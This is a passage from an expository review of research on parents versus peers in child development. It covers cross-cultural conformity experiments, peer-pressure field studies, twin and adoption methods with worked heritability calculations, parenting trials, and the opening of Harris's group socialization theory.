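Bronfenbrenner attributed the Soviet result to the way Soviet schools used the peer group. Each row of desks competed with the others, and teachers rewarded or punished the row as a whole. Pupils reported each other's lapses and criticized their own in public. A Soviet child who joined in a prank could therefore get his friends punished or lose them a reward, so they had a reason to disapprove. In the radio interview *Dr. Urie Bronfenbrenner discusses his book "Two Worlds of Childhood"* (WFMT, 1970), he said that American children follow their peers just as much, so that "it's conformity in both cases". The interview also mentions a study that asked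 children what they would do about a friend who was misbehaving. Three-quarters of the Russian children said they would raise it with the friend, and fewer than 1% said it was none of their business, compared with 11% of Swiss children.

If this is right, children who want their peers' approval will side with or against adults depending on what they think their peers want. Some evidence for this comes from Scotland, where the prospect of classmates seeing the answers lowered scores more than anywhere else in the table. Beloff and Temperley found that the Scottish children whom classmates liked best sided least with adults, even with no audience. A Scottish child who wanted to be popular therefore had a fairly good reason to give answers that went against adults.

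However, the Soviet children may have given respectable answers because they expected adults to hear about them anyway. In a classroom where pupils report each other's misconduct, telling classmates something is not very different from telling the teacher.

Results from the other countries also don't fit the Soviet–American contrast neatly. Czechoslovakia and Poland also had communist governments, yet children there moved further towards their friends than American children did. West German children moved slightly the other way, although they had no Soviet-style collective. They also reacted more strongly than any other group to the prospect of their parents seeing their answers. This fits a separate finding by Bronfenbrenner's colleague Edward Devereux that German children gave more adult-approved answers when their teacher stayed in the room, while the teacher's presence made no significant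 difference to American children.

Bronfenbrenner tried to isolate the effect of the collective by comparing two kinds of Soviet school. His first sample was 188 boarding-school pupils, who saw little of their families. He reasoned that day pupils, who went home to parents and neighbourhood friends, would hear more conflicting messages and side with adults less. The 165 day pupils he tested did score lower, averaging 12.20 across the three forms against 14.83 for the boarders. But nobody assigned children to boarding schools at random, so the two groups may have differed before they arrived. Boarders in Britain also sided with adults more than day pupils did, although their schools had no such collectives. Something about boarding schools in general, or about the families that use them, could account for both results.

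Shepherd looked for similar differences within one country, testing 487 American children from Mormon church classes, Catholic schools and public schools. He expected children from more tightly knit communities to hold more firmly to adult standards under pressure. Overall, the Mormon children sided most with adults and the public school children least, although many of the differences were small. He also wrote new stories about helping people, such as lending a bicycle to a paper boy with a burst tyre when one's friends want to ride on. On these stories, the Mormon children were no more likely than the others to do the right thing when they expected no audience or an audience of classmates. Their stronger conformity to adult standards was mainly about staying out of mischief.

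Shepherd also doubted that the scoring captured what adults want. For example, a child gets points for informing on her friends, which he suspected most adults wouldn't approve of. This could help explain why British and Israeli children moved slightly towards their friends when they thought their parents would see. They may have cared a good deal about their parents' approval and believed that their parents dislike tell-tales.

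Nearly all of these children were about the same age, so comparing countries reveals little about whether children's responses change during adolescence. A Swedish study, *Developmental Trends in Reaction to Social Pressure from Adults Versus Peers*, gave the test to four grades with average ages from about 11 to 14. Older children sided less with adults and more with peers, and the trend was almost linear. Overall, the Swedish children barely reacted to the prospect of their parents seeing their answers, but reacted substantially to the prospect of their classmates seeing them. The trend with age may also partly explain why the Swiss, who were on average a year older than the other groups, had the lowest scores in the table.

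The Swedish trend is the closest thing in this research to a direct observation of the shift from parents to peers, but the test's design partly produces that result. Every story offers a choice between friends and adults, so a child can't move away from one without moving towards the other. Berndt, who asked about parents and friends separately, found that conformity to both declined after ninth grade. A single scale would have shown those declines as a shift towards one group or as no change.

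### A real choice in front of classmates

Bursztyn and Jensen (2015), in *How Does Peer Pressure Affect Educational Investments?*, gave teenagers a decision with consequences instead of asking them to respond to stories. At four high schools in a poor part of Los Angeles, they offered 825 eleventh-graders a free online course to prepare for the SAT, an exam that many American colleges use in admissions. Schools normally paid about $200 per pupil for the course, and pupils at one of the four schools guessed that it was worth $260.

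The researchers used two versions of the sign-up form that differed by one word. In one, they promised to keep the pupil's decision private from everyone, "including the other students in the room", and in the other they replaced "including" with "except". They handed out the two versions alternately along the rows and collected the forms before letting pupils talk.

In ordinary classes, 72% of pupils signed up when they expected privacy, but only 61% did when they expected their classmates to know. In honours classes, which cover the same subjects at a more demanding level, expecting classmates to know made no detectable difference (93% signed up, compared with 92% who expected privacy).

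Honours pupils might care less about privacy, or want the course more. To account for this, Bursztyn and Jensen looked at the 343 pupils who took between one and three honours classes and spent the rest of the day in ordinary ones. The type of class they were in when the researchers arrived was largely an accident of the timetable. Among pupils with the same number of honours classes, the prospect of classmates knowing their decision lowered sign-up by 15 to 17 percentage points in an ordinary class and raised it by 7 to 9 points in an honours class. The evidence is statistically weaker for the increase than for the decrease.

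The contrast looks larger among pupils who took exactly two honours classes. In a working-paper version of the study, Bursztyn and Jensen put the effect for them at 25 points in each direction. Macmillan's *Peer Power*, a textbook chapter, reports that when classmates would know, 97% signed up in an honours class and 54% in an ordinary one. But only 107 pupils were in this group, split among four conditions, so the smaller estimates from the larger group are more reliable.

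These pupils had the same kinds of parents and the same prospects whichever room they were in, but whether they accepted an offer worth a couple of hundred dollars depended on which classmates would find out. Classmates could make them more or less likely to accept, as we would expect from Bronfenbrenner's explanation of the Soviet results. In an honours class, pupils could look good in front of other teenagers by doing what most parents would have wanted.

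The researchers also asked pupils how important it was to be popular at their school. In ordinary classes, those who rated it at least 3 out of 5 were 20 points less likely to sign up when classmates would know. The drop among the rest was 4 points and not statistically significant. This suggests that pupils wanted approval and weren't just responding to a hint about the course's quality. But the difference between the two groups was not significant under the stricter tests that Bursztyn and Jensen applied, so it is supporting evidence at best.

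Pupils may also have misjudged their classmates. In the ordinary classes, 65% of those who took no honours classes signed up when they expected their decision to stay private. A pupil who turned the course down to avoid looking keen therefore probably had many classmates who wanted it too.

The same paper has a second piece of evidence, from software that more than a hundred high schools used for remedial English and maths. In September 2011 its maker began to display the names of the three highest scorers in each class, in the school and among all users. This was meant to motivate pupils, but the average number of correct answers a day fell by 24%. Among pupils who had been in the top quarter of their class, and so were most likely to be named, it fell by 40%, from 4.8 to 2.9. These pupils mostly attempted fewer questions, including at home.

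Some of that larger drop would probably have happened anyway, because pupils who stand out in one month tend to be closer to average in the next. Bursztyn and Jensen reply that a month is long enough for luck to even out, and that the end of a lucky streak would mainly lower the share of answers pupils got right, not the number of questions they tried. They also ran the same comparison around 218 later dates in that school year and found no change as large among these pupils. A return to the average also can't explain why pupils as a whole did worse. But Bursztyn and Jensen can't fully rule out that pupils tried less hard because they learned how well they were doing compared with everyone else.

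Teenagers might fear that their classmates will disapprove of hard work or think they aren't clever. In *Cool to be Smart or Smart to be Cool*, Bursztyn, Egorov and Jensen offered an SAT preparation package in a low-income area and in a better-off one, and found that peer pressure reduced sign-up in both. They distinguish schools where pupils look down on effort from schools where pupils admire ability. In a school of the second kind, a girl might avoid the course because a poor result would show that she isn't clever. Being watched by classmates can therefore discourage studying even when they share parents' respect for academic success.

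None of these experiments sets parents directly against peers. Both versions of the Los Angeles form kept the decision from parents, so the study doesn't show whether a promise to tell them would have mattered more or less than a promise to tell classmates.

### Opinions from adults and from teenagers

Other experiments show people an opinion and vary its supposed source. Knoll and colleagues did this in *Social Influence on Risk Perception During Adolescence*, the 2015 study that found a steady decline in social influence from late childhood. They asked 563 visitors to the Science Museum in London, aged 8 to 59, to rate how risky various everyday situations were. The visitors then saw a rating that supposedly came from adults or from teenagers, and rated the situation again.

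People of all ages moved towards the ratings they saw. Most age groups moved further towards the adults' ratings than towards the teenagers', but 12- to 14-year-olds moved further towards the teenagers'. Since the participants saw both kinds of opinion in the same way, differences in the time they spent with parents and friends can't directly explain this. The experiment is therefore better evidence than a diary or a questionnaire that young adolescents give other teenagers' views unusual weight.

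The study also suggests that this preference is brief, and it doesn't show that the participants wanted the teenagers' approval. The adults and teenagers were anonymous strangers who would never learn what the participants had answered. A thirteen-year-old may just think that other teenagers know more about the risks teenagers face. The adults also weren't the participants' parents, whose opinions could count for more or less than a stranger's.

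In *Parents Versus Peers*, a 2018 study by Guassi Moreira and colleagues, young adults played a card game in which a gain for one of their own parents could mean a loss for a close friend, and the reverse. When the parent's and friend's interests conflicted, the players tended to favour the parent. The players were past their teens, so the result doesn't show what a fourteen-year-old would do. The game also tested whose interests people put first, which may have little to do with whose approval they want. Someone can feel more obliged to his mother than to his best friend and still choose his clothes to please the friend.

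### What an audience can show about lasting values

Researchers can test whether someone's approval matters at the moment of choosing by telling participants that this person will find out what they say or do. This method is a poor test of whether approval changes what participants believe, because it measures the difference between their public and private answers. If an American child sides with his friends only when they will see the chart, this suggests, if anything, that his private standards are intact.

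Bronfenbrenner's procedure doesn't test whether public conformity turns into private conviction. Researchers would have to ask the same children again weeks later, with no audience. People sometimes come to believe what they have said in public, and an audience that is present every school day for ten years may change children's private beliefs even though a single announcement can't.

The scores given without an audience are better evidence of the children's values. In that condition, the Soviet boarders scored more than 11 points higher than the American children, while no audience changed any country's score by more than 3.2 points. Most of the difference between the two countries therefore did not depend on which audience the researchers announced. But even the private answers went to adult researchers, and a child used to strict supervision may not have believed the promise of secrecy.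 If the difference was real, it could have come from parents, teachers, classmates or the state, all of which differed between the two countries.

A passing wish for approval can still have lasting consequences. After the Los Angeles experiment, Bursztyn and Jensen checked which pupils later activated their accounts for the SAT course. In ordinary classes, 57% of those who had expected privacy did so, compared with about 49% of those who had expected their classmates to know, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. Pupils who missed the course because of one decision made with their classmates in mind may have valued college just as much as the others.

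## Twin studies, adoption studies and parenting trials

Parents' lasting influence on their children is hard to isolate because parents give them genes as well as a home. A man who reads a lot may have learned to love books from a mother who read to him every night, or he may have inherited whatever makes reading easy and pleasant for both of them. A twin study, *Why does perceived parenting in adolescence predict maladaptive personality* (2025), suggests that some of the same genes may affect both how adolescents describe their parents and their adult personalities. A link between reported parenting and personality may therefore be partly genetic, even when they are measured years apart.

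### How researchers split twin correlations

Identical twins have virtually the same DNA. Fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genetic variants on which people differ. Researchers measure a trait in many pairs of both kinds, raised together, and calculate how closely the two members of a pair resemble each other. They then divide the differences between people into three shares that add up to 1:

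- Heritability (h²) is the share of the differences, within one population, that goes with genetic differences.
- Shared environment (c²) is the share due to whatever non-genetic causes make children raised in one home alike.
- Nonshared environment (e²) is everything left over, including chance and measurement error.

If identical twins resemble each other because of all their genes and their common home, and fraternal twins because of half their genes and their common home, the two correlations are

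r(identical) = h² + c²

r(fraternal) = ½h² + c²

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves half the heritability, so

h² = 2 × [r(identical) − r(fraternal)]

c² = 2 × r(fraternal) − r(identical)

e² = 1 − r(identical)

Suppose sociability correlates at 0.60 between identical twins and 0.40 between fraternal twins. Heritability is then 2 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.40, shared environment is (2 × 0.40) − 0.60 = 0.20, and nonshared environment is 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. A fifth of the variation in sociability would be associated with the home people grew up in.

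Now suppose that the correlations are 0.50 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins. Heritability is then 0.50, shared environment is 0 and nonshared environment is 0.50. Fraternal twins are exactly half as alike as identical twins, as expected if only genes made twins alike, so growing up in the same home has not made them any more similar.

*Fifty Years of Twin Studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015) pooled 2,748 publications covering 17,804 traits, from blood pressure to religious belief. Across all traits, the average correlation was 0.64 for identical twins and 0.34 for fraternal twins. Applying the formulas to these averages gives a heritability of 0.60 and a shared-environment estimate of only 0.04.

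The original publications reported a lower average heritability, 0.49, and a higher average shared environment, 0.17. Polderman and colleagues attribute the difference to how twin researchers usually estimate shared environment. They estimate it only when the correlation between fraternal twins is more than half that between identical twins, and otherwise set it to zero. This raises the average because it keeps chance errors that increase the estimate but drops those that would make it negative.

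The averages also hide large differences between traits. The table shows the results of applying the formulas to some of the pooled correlations, which combine people of all ages.

| Trait | Identical twins | Fraternal twins | Heritability | Shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperament and personality | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.48 | −0.01 |
| Conduct disorders | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Disorders due to alcohol | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
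| Disorders due to tobacco | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Social values | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Hyperkinetic disorders (such as ADHD) | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.78 | −0.13 |

The shared home seems to matter for values, drinking, smoking and breaking rules, which parents and teenagers argue about, but hardly at all for personality. The figure for social values comes from far fewer studies than the one for personality. The figure for hyperkinetic disorders is negative, which is impossible for a share of the differences, so at least one of the assumptions behind the formulas must be wrong for that trait.

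### Objections to the method

The most familiar objection is that parents may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins. If this extra similarity in treatment accounted for 0.05 of the identical twins' correlation of 0.60 in the first invented case, the correlation without it would be 0.55. Heritability would then be 0.30 instead of 0.40, and shared environment 0.25 instead of 0.20. A small error in one correlation can noticeably change the estimates of both genetic and shared environmental influence.

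Defenders of twin studies reply that parents may treat identical twins alike because the twins behave alike. Researchers have also studied families in which parents were wrong about whether their twins were identical, and generally found that the parents' belief made little difference to how similar the twins were.

Couples tend to resemble each other, which causes an error in the other direction. If people who do well at school have children together, their fraternal twins will share more than half of the relevant genetic variants. The formulas then count some genetic resemblance as shared environment.

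Another difficulty is that genetic effects don't always add up neatly. The effect of one variant can depend on which other variant a person has inherited at the same place in the genome. Identical twins share all such effects, while fraternal twins share on average only a quarter of them. Suppose that these effects account for 0.20 of the differences in a trait, ordinary additive genetic effects for another 0.20, and shared environment for 0.10. The correlations would be

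r(identical) = 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.50

r(fraternal) = 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.25

These are the same correlations as in the second invented case, so the formulas would estimate shared environment at zero even though it accounts for a tenth of the differences. *Illuminating the origins of the intergenerational transmission of psychopathology* points out that twin studies can miss non-additive genetic effects when shared environment also has an effect. Polderman and colleagues note that researchers can't estimate both at once from twin correlations alone.

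Heritability can also include the effects of what parents do. If a girl who likes stories asks for more books and her parents buy them, the books may improve her reading. Her identical twin would probably ask for books too, so the formulas count the benefit as genetic. A trait can therefore be highly heritable and still change if parents act differently.

Adoption studies are a partial check on twin studies, because they don't depend on how parents treat twins. For psychological problems before adulthood, the two methods give similar estimates of how much shared environment matters, so unequal treatment of twins is unlikely to explain those estimates.

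### How the estimates change with age

In pooled results from 490 twin and adoption studies, shared environment accounts for roughly 10% to 19% of the differences among children and adolescents in conduct disorder, anxiety, depression and several related problems. It has almost no detectable effect on ADHD. The family home thus measurably affects many young people, but for several traits the effect is much smaller in older samples.

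| Trait | Childhood | Adolescence | Adulthood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | about 30% | near 0% | not given |
| Conduct problems | 44% | not significant | not significant |
| Leisure exercise, males | 51% | 23% | little |
| Leisure exercise, females | 62% | 28% | little |

The figures for cognitive ability come from a summary in *The Etiology of Science Performance*. The figures for conduct problems come from *Genetic and environmental influences on conduct and antisocial personality problems*, which uses twin data collected over more than 27 years. The exercise figures come from *Genetic Pathways Underlying Individual Differences in Regular Physical Activity* and are based on self-reports, but measurements from wearable devices show a similar fall in the contribution of shared environment, from 55% in children under 12 to 2% in adults.

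The influence of shared environment could fade in adult samples because adults no longer live with their parents and siblings. This is plausible for exercise because living with a spouse accounts for 20% to 24% of the differences in exercise, though couples may also have chosen each other partly for their habits. But moving out can't fully explain the decline for cognitive ability. *How Family Environment Works* describes a study that followed adopted children from birth. The correlation between their IQ and their adoptive parents' IQ was 0.20 at ages 3 to 4, 0.07 at age 7, and zero at ages 12 and 16, when most would still have been living at home.

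Researchers often suggest that older children increasingly choose their own surroundings, partly according to their genes. A boy who dislikes reading will read at six if his mother sits beside him, but at fifteen he can spend the afternoon playing football. This fits the rise in the heritability of cognitive ability with age. Haworth et al. (2010) studied 11,000 pairs of twins from four countries and found that heritability rose from 41% at age 9 to 55% at 12 and 66% at 17. Briley and Tucker-Drob (2013) describe an older analysis of 103 twin studies that found the same pattern. Heritability was higher for older twins (a correlation of 0.36 with age), and the share of variation due to shared environment was lower (−0.37).

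Cognitive ability is not typical in this respect, however. Across all traits, Polderman and colleagues found that both heritability and the influence of shared environment fell after adolescence, so the influence of nonshared environment grew. Heritability therefore doesn't necessarily rise when the influence of the home declines.

Some studies find little or no decline in the influence of shared environment. *Social isolation and poor mental health in young people* reports that shared environment accounted for 25% to 42% of the differences in conduct problems in a group studied at ages 12 and 18. *The Etiology of Science Performance* reports that shared environment became more important for school science between ages 9 and 12. The meta-analysis *Sex Differences in Genetic and Environmental Influences on Adolescent Depressive Symptoms* reports that shared environment accounted for 13% of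 the differences in depressive symptoms among girls and 1% among boys.

The link between home life and behaviour can stay steady while the genetic and environmental contributions to it change. In *Developmental change in the association between adolescent depressive symptoms*, the correlation between the home environment and depressive symptoms was 0.44 in childhood and 0.43 in adolescence. Shared environment accounted for 70% of that link in childhood but 48% in adolescence, while the genetic part rose from 30% to 40%.

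Studies rarely detect an effect of shared environment on personality at any age after childhood. *The etiological relationship between the general factors of psychopathology and personality* followed twins from adolescence into young adulthood. Genetic differences accounted for about half of the differences in personality, and the twins' shared home accounted for none. Environmental influences on personality also seem to last longer in adults than in young children, in whom they contribute almost nothing to stability over time. This favours the "revisionist" view of parents' effects, in which later experience overwrites the effects of earlier experience.

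### Korean adoptees placed by queue

Adoption separates the effects of the home from those of the parents' genes, provided that agencies don't match children to parents who resemble them. In *How Large Are the Effects from Changes in Family Environment?*, Sacerdote (2007) studied Holt International Children's Services, which didn't match them this way and placed Korean children with American families on a first-come, first-served basis. Each week, Holt sent five to ten approved applications to Korea, where staff assigned the next available child to the next family, so which child a couple got could depend on whether their paperwork took eight weeks or nine.

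Parents could ask for a child of a particular sex only if all their existing children were of the other sex, and Sacerdote took account of the child's sex in his analysis. He left out children with special needs, whom parents did choose. He found that the parents' income and education didn't predict the child's weight, height or age on arrival, so the placements were close to random.

The study covered 1,650 adoptees, whose average age was 28, and 1,196 of the families' other children. Unrelated children raised together share only their environment, so the correlation between them is a direct estimate of shared environment. The correlation between biological siblings raised together also includes half the heritability. For years of education, the two correlations were 0.157 and 0.378, which gives a heritability of 2 × (0.378 − 0.157), or 0.44. The table shows the results for several outcomes.

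| Outcome | Shared environment | Heritability | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks alcohol | 34% | 6% | 61% |
| Graduated from a nationally ranked college | 25% | 34% | 42% |
| Years of education | 16% | 44% | 40% |
| Smokes | 15% | 27% | 58% |
| Family income (log scale) | 14% | 32% | 54% |
| Body mass index | 12% | 31% | 58% |
| Height | 1% | 86% | 13% |

Families mattered most for drinking. Having an adoptive mother who drank raised an adoptee's chance of drinking by about 19 percentage points, and mothers passed on drinking almost as strongly to adopted children as to biological ones. Friends also influence drinking, as the follow-up studies of teenagers found. Whether someone drinks at all at 28 may depend more on what was normal at home, and how much he drinks at 16 more on his friends. Sacerdote asked only whether the adoptees drank, not how much.

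By contrast, a mother's weight was unrelated to her adopted child's weight. Each additional year of a mother's education was associated with 0.32 more years of education for biological children but only 0.09 more for adopted ones. Roughly 28% of the resemblance in education between mothers and their biological children therefore came from upbringing, and the rest came from genes or conditions before adoption.

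Families can have a considerable effect even when they seem to explain only a small share of the differences between people. Sacerdote compared adoptees in small families in which both parents had degrees with adoptees in large families in which neither parent did. The first group averaged 0.75 more years of education, and its members were 16 percentage points more likely to finish four years of college and 23 points more likely to graduate from a ranked college. The groups did not differ in smoking, and the difference in income was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

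If shared environment accounts for 0.157 of the variance in years of education, a home one standard deviation better raises a child's education by the square root of that share, or about 0.40 standard deviations. The standard deviation of education among the adoptees was 2.15 years, so the gain is about 0.85 years. Sacerdote calls such effects large, but the economist Bryan Caplan disputes that description in *Adjective-Coefficient Disconnect in Sacerdote*.

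Shared environment also covers more than parents. A family comes with a neighbourhood, a school and siblings, and any of these could make two adoptees alike. An adoptee might have started to drink because an older brother did, for example. Sacerdote found no significant effect of neighbourhood characteristics once he controlled for family characteristics, though he concedes that this was not a powerful test.

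Only 34% of the families in the main mailing replied, and parents reported how their adult children had turned out. When Sacerdote asked some of the children directly, their answers matched their parents' closely on education (a correlation of 0.89) but less closely on drinking (0.48). Parents who assumed that their children drank as they did would have inflated the figure for drinking. A second survey of families that had not replied suggested that the first respondents were not just the parents of successful children.

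### Why a small share does not mean no effect

Judith Rich Harris took the small estimated effect of shared environment in adults as evidence that parents have little lasting effect on personality, a conclusion that critics such as Andrew Collins and Deborah Vandell disputed. The estimates do rule out the idea that warm, orderly homes make all the children in them into much warmer and more orderly adults, because adult siblings would then resemble each other more than their genes predict. But several kinds of parental influence would leave the estimate near zero.

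Children may respond differently to the same parent. If a strict father makes one son careful and the other rebellious, he has made them less alike, so his effect counts as nonshared environment. If genes determine how children react, identical twins will react the same way, and some of the father's effect will count as heritability instead.

Parents also treat each of their children differently. A mother may be warmer to the child who was easier as a baby, and any effect of that extra warmth adds to the differences between siblings. If two sisters have the same friends, and those friends make them more alike, the effect counts as shared environment. The division between shared and nonshared environment therefore does not separate parents' influence from peers'.

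Very bad homes can do great harm and still barely affect the estimate, because they are rare. Suppose that one home in a hundred is so neglectful that it lowers a child's adult score on some trait by a full standard deviation. The share of the differences that this produces is about

0.01 × 0.99 × 1² ≈ 0.01

Neglect would therefore account for 1% of the differences, even though it had moved a typical neglected child from the 50th percentile to the 16th. The figure could be lower in real studies, because neglectful families seldom volunteer for research and adoption agencies turn them away. Couples adopting through Holt had to have been married for at least three years, have an income above 125% of the poverty line and pass a criminal background check. Sacerdote points out that their education and income still varied about as much as in the general population. The screening probably reduced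 variation in cruelty or neglect more than variation in education.

Something that nearly all parents do can't explain much of the difference between their children. A child who never heard speech would not learn to speak, but almost every parent talks to their baby, so talking accounts for few of the differences in whether adults can speak. If every parent in a country became a little more patient, every child might benefit without any change in the twin correlations.

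### Identical twins with different treatment

Researchers can look for such effects by comparing identical twins whose mother was warmer to one than to the other. The twins have the same genes, parents, neighbourhood and family income, so none of these can explain a later difference between them. Wertz, Moffitt and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Parenting in Childhood Predicts Personality in Early Adulthood*, using data on 2,232 British twins followed from early childhood to age 18.

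When the twins were 5 and again at 10, interviewers asked each mother to talk for five minutes about each child. Trained raters scored her warmth and dissatisfaction from what she said and her tone of voice. One mother called her daughter "my ray of sunshine", while another said she wished she had never had her child. When the twins were 18, a different interviewer visited each twin and rated the twin's personality without knowing the earlier results.

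The table shows how many standard deviations higher a young person scored for each standard deviation of extra affection. The first column compares everyone in the study, and the second compares identical twins with each other.

| Trait at 18 | Whole group | Within identical pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to experience | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Agreeableness | 0.18 | 0.13 |
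| Extraversion | 0.12 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Neuroticism | −0.08 | −0.03 (not significant) |

When Wertz and colleagues compared identical twins, the associations of affection with openness and conscientiousness fell by about half. The remaining associations are small. With a coefficient of 0.13, one standard deviation more affection would move an eighteen-year-old from the 50th percentile of conscientiousness to the 55th.

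Such effects are also too small to conflict with the twin studies of personality. A coefficient of 0.13 means that affection accounts for 1.7% (0.13²) of the variation in a trait. Identical twins shared only about half of the variation in affection, so affection would add less than 1% to shared environment, which few twin studies could detect.

A twin's difficult behaviour might have made the mother colder, rather than her coldness affecting the twin. Wertz and colleagues therefore adjusted for behavioural and emotional problems at age 5, and the results hardly changed. Adjusting for how much family support the twins felt they had at 18 also made little difference, which suggests that the effect didn't depend on continuing warmth. When the researchers excluded 147 families with evidence of maltreatment, the coefficient for conscientiousness stayed at 0.12, but the one for agreeableness fell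 to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

The interviewers were strangers to the twins, so these results bear on whether parents' influence extends beyond the home. Ratings by people who knew the twins well, mostly mothers and co-twins, gave larger coefficients for conscientiousness (0.23) and agreeableness (0.18). The effect may be stronger within the family, a short visit may be a poor way to judge character, or mothers who preferred one twin may have continued to describe that twin more favourably.

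The comparison can't rule out every other difference between twins. One twin may have had an illness or a kinder teacher before the age of 10 that affected both his behaviour and his mother's feelings. The twins were also only 18, and many would still have been in close contact with their parents. In PsyPost's *Maternal warmth in childhood predicts key personality traits years later*, Wertz calls the effects "quite small" and says the team is still following the twins and repeating the study in Germany.

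PsyPost's *Twins study finds no appreciable effect of parenting on motivation* (2022) describes an earlier German study in which Michael Grätz, Volker Lang and Martin Diewald compared twins in early adolescence. They found that neither parents' activities with the twins nor extracurricular activities affected the twins' noncognitive skills, such as motivation. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because doing more things with a child is different from being fonder of her. Both studies could also miss an effect of parenting that is the same for both twins.

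Adoption studies can separate a child's effect on parents from the parents' effect on the child. The review *Parental characteristics and offspring mental health and related outcomes* describes one that followed 316 families until the children were four and a half and found influence in both directions. Toddlers whose birth mothers had low motivation tended to be less socially motivated, and their adoptive parents were then more hostile to them. Adoptive parents' hostility in turn predicted more disruptive behaviour with other children, with coefficients from 0.11 to 0.28.

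### Genes that parents did not pass on

Researchers can also use DNA to look for parents' effects. Each parent passes on only half of their genetic variants to a child. The variants that a mother doesn't pass on can't affect her son through his own DNA, so if they predict how well he does at school, they probably do so through the environment that she or her relatives created for him.

To test this, researchers combine the many genetic variants associated with longer schooling into a single score. In *The nature of nurture*, Kong and colleagues (2018) studied 21,637 Icelanders and found that the score for variants their parents had not passed on to them predicted their education about 30% as strongly as the score for variants their parents had passed on. In *Robust genetic nurture effects on education*, Wang and colleagues (2021) pooled results from 38,654 families and found a coefficient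 of 0.17 for the direct effect of children's own genes and 0.08 for the indirect effect of their parents' genes.

Parenting may not account for all of that 0.08. *Why we need families* warns that similarity between spouses and ancestral differences between groups can distort such results, and that measured DNA captures only a small part of the genetic influence that family studies find. Nivard and colleagues (2024), in *More than nature and nurture*, examined 37,117 sets of Norwegian parents and children, including cousins whose parents were siblings. They found that processes within the nuclear family couldn't by themselves explain the indirect effects on school achievement. Some of what looks like a mother's influence may therefore come from advantages that her extended family has had for generations. All these results also concern education, for which Sacerdote had already found an effect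 of the home, and they provide little evidence about personality.

### Trials that changed parenting

The most direct test is to change how randomly chosen parents behave and see what happens to their children. Random selection leaves only chance genetic differences between the groups, and the test can reveal an effect that all the children share. However, Wertz and colleagues note that few trials have followed children into adulthood and that the effects of programmes often fade.

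Over shorter periods, gains generally last. Van Aar and colleagues (2017), in *Sustained, fade-out or sleeper effects?*, pooled trials of programmes for parents of disruptive children and found that improvements at the end of the programme generally persisted in follow-ups of up to three years. But parents who have just taken a course may see their children more favourably, so evidence from outside the home is more informative.

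In *Early Prevention of Antisocial Personality*, Scott, Briskman and O'Connor (2014) followed up two British trials of group training for parents. One began with 120 children aged 3 to 7 whose antisocial behaviour was severe enough for a clinic. When the researchers reassessed 93 of them at ages 10 to 17, the odds of oppositional defiant disorder, a persistent pattern of anger and defiance, were a fifth as high in the trained group as in the comparison group. The trained parents' children also read better, but neither they nor their teachers reported less antisocial behaviour than in the comparison group. In the other trial, which recruited 109 children with milder problems from the community, the training had no significant lasting effect.

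An American trial found clearer effects outside the home. In *Testing the Oregon delinquency model with 9-year follow-up of the Oregon Divorce Study*, Forgatch and colleagues (2009) studied 238 recently separated mothers and their sons, and offered a randomly chosen group of the mothers training in how to encourage and discipline their boys. Over the next nine years, those mothers' sons had lower teacher ratings of delinquency and fewer arrests than the other boys. The boys did not attend the sessions, so the change presumably began with their mothers. The two trials had different results on whether better parenting affects behavior at school, and neither followed the children far into adulthood.

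Programmes that start earlier have longer follow-ups, but they change more than parenting. In Elmira, New York, researchers randomly assigned 400 pregnant women to different services, which for some included nurse visits until the child was two. Olds and colleagues (1998) traced the children at 15. Among those with poor, unmarried mothers, the visited group averaged 0.20 arrests and the comparison group 0.45. Eckenrode and colleagues (2010) reported that 10% of girls in the visited group had been arrested by 19, compared with 30% in the comparison group, but there were few effects among boys. The nurses also advised women on health in pregnancy and helped them plan further children and find work, any of which could have contributed.

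In Kingston, Jamaica, health workers visited poor families every week for two years and showed mothers how to play and talk with their toddlers. The trial included 129 children with stunted growth. *Labor market returns to an early childhood stimulation intervention in Jamaica* (Gertler et al., 2014) found that about twenty years later, those whose families had been visited earned 25% more than the rest. The health workers played with the children too, so the gain may not be due entirely to the mothers, and its size is uncertain because the trial was so small. But the gain appeared outside the family, in wages paid by employers. The children also came from much poorer homes than those in most twin and adoption studies, and better care may help a child more in a poor home than in one that already has books, toys and enough to eat.

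## Group socialization theory and its tests

In twin and adoption studies, about half of the variation in adult personality is associated with genetic differences and very little with the shared home. Nobody has traced the rest to a cause. Judith Rich Harris, who had spent years writing textbooks on child development, came to think that researchers were looking for that cause in the wrong place. In *Where Is the Child's Environment?*, Harris (1995) proposed that the experiences that permanently change a child's behavior take place outside the home, among other children.

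In a thought experiment, Harris predicted that children would grow into the same sort of adults if they all stayed in their homes, schools, neighbourhoods and cultures but had their parents switched around. She accepted that children love and depend on their parents, and she made an exception for parents who seriously injure their children. Her claim covered only the range of families that researchers had studied.

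### How children learn to behave in public

Harris started from the idea that children learn separately how to behave in each setting. In one set of experiments, six-month-old babies learned to kick a foot to make a mobile move. If nothing changed, they still remembered two weeks later. But if the researchers changed the playpen's liner from yellow with green squares to green with yellow squares, the babies stared at the mobile the next day as if they had never seen it. Older children do something similar when they speak Polish to their parents and English at school. A boy may learn that crying over a grazed knee brings comfort at home and mockery in the playground. He has the same genes in both places, so he will still be recognizably the same boy. But Harris thought that what he learned in one place would carry over to the other only if it proved useful there.

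Harris drew on the work of the social psychologist John Turner to explain how children learn what suits the playground. Children sort people into categories such as boys, girls and adults, decide which ones they belong to, and adopt the standards of others in their category. The category that matters can change from minute to minute. In a study of dodgeball, girls aged 11 to 13 played competitively when no boys were in the game. When boys joined in, Hopi girls in Arizona stood with their arms folded, and African American girls in Chicago chatted and ate snacks. The girls were taller and heavier than the boys, and when researchers asked them why the boys always won, they said the boys cheated.

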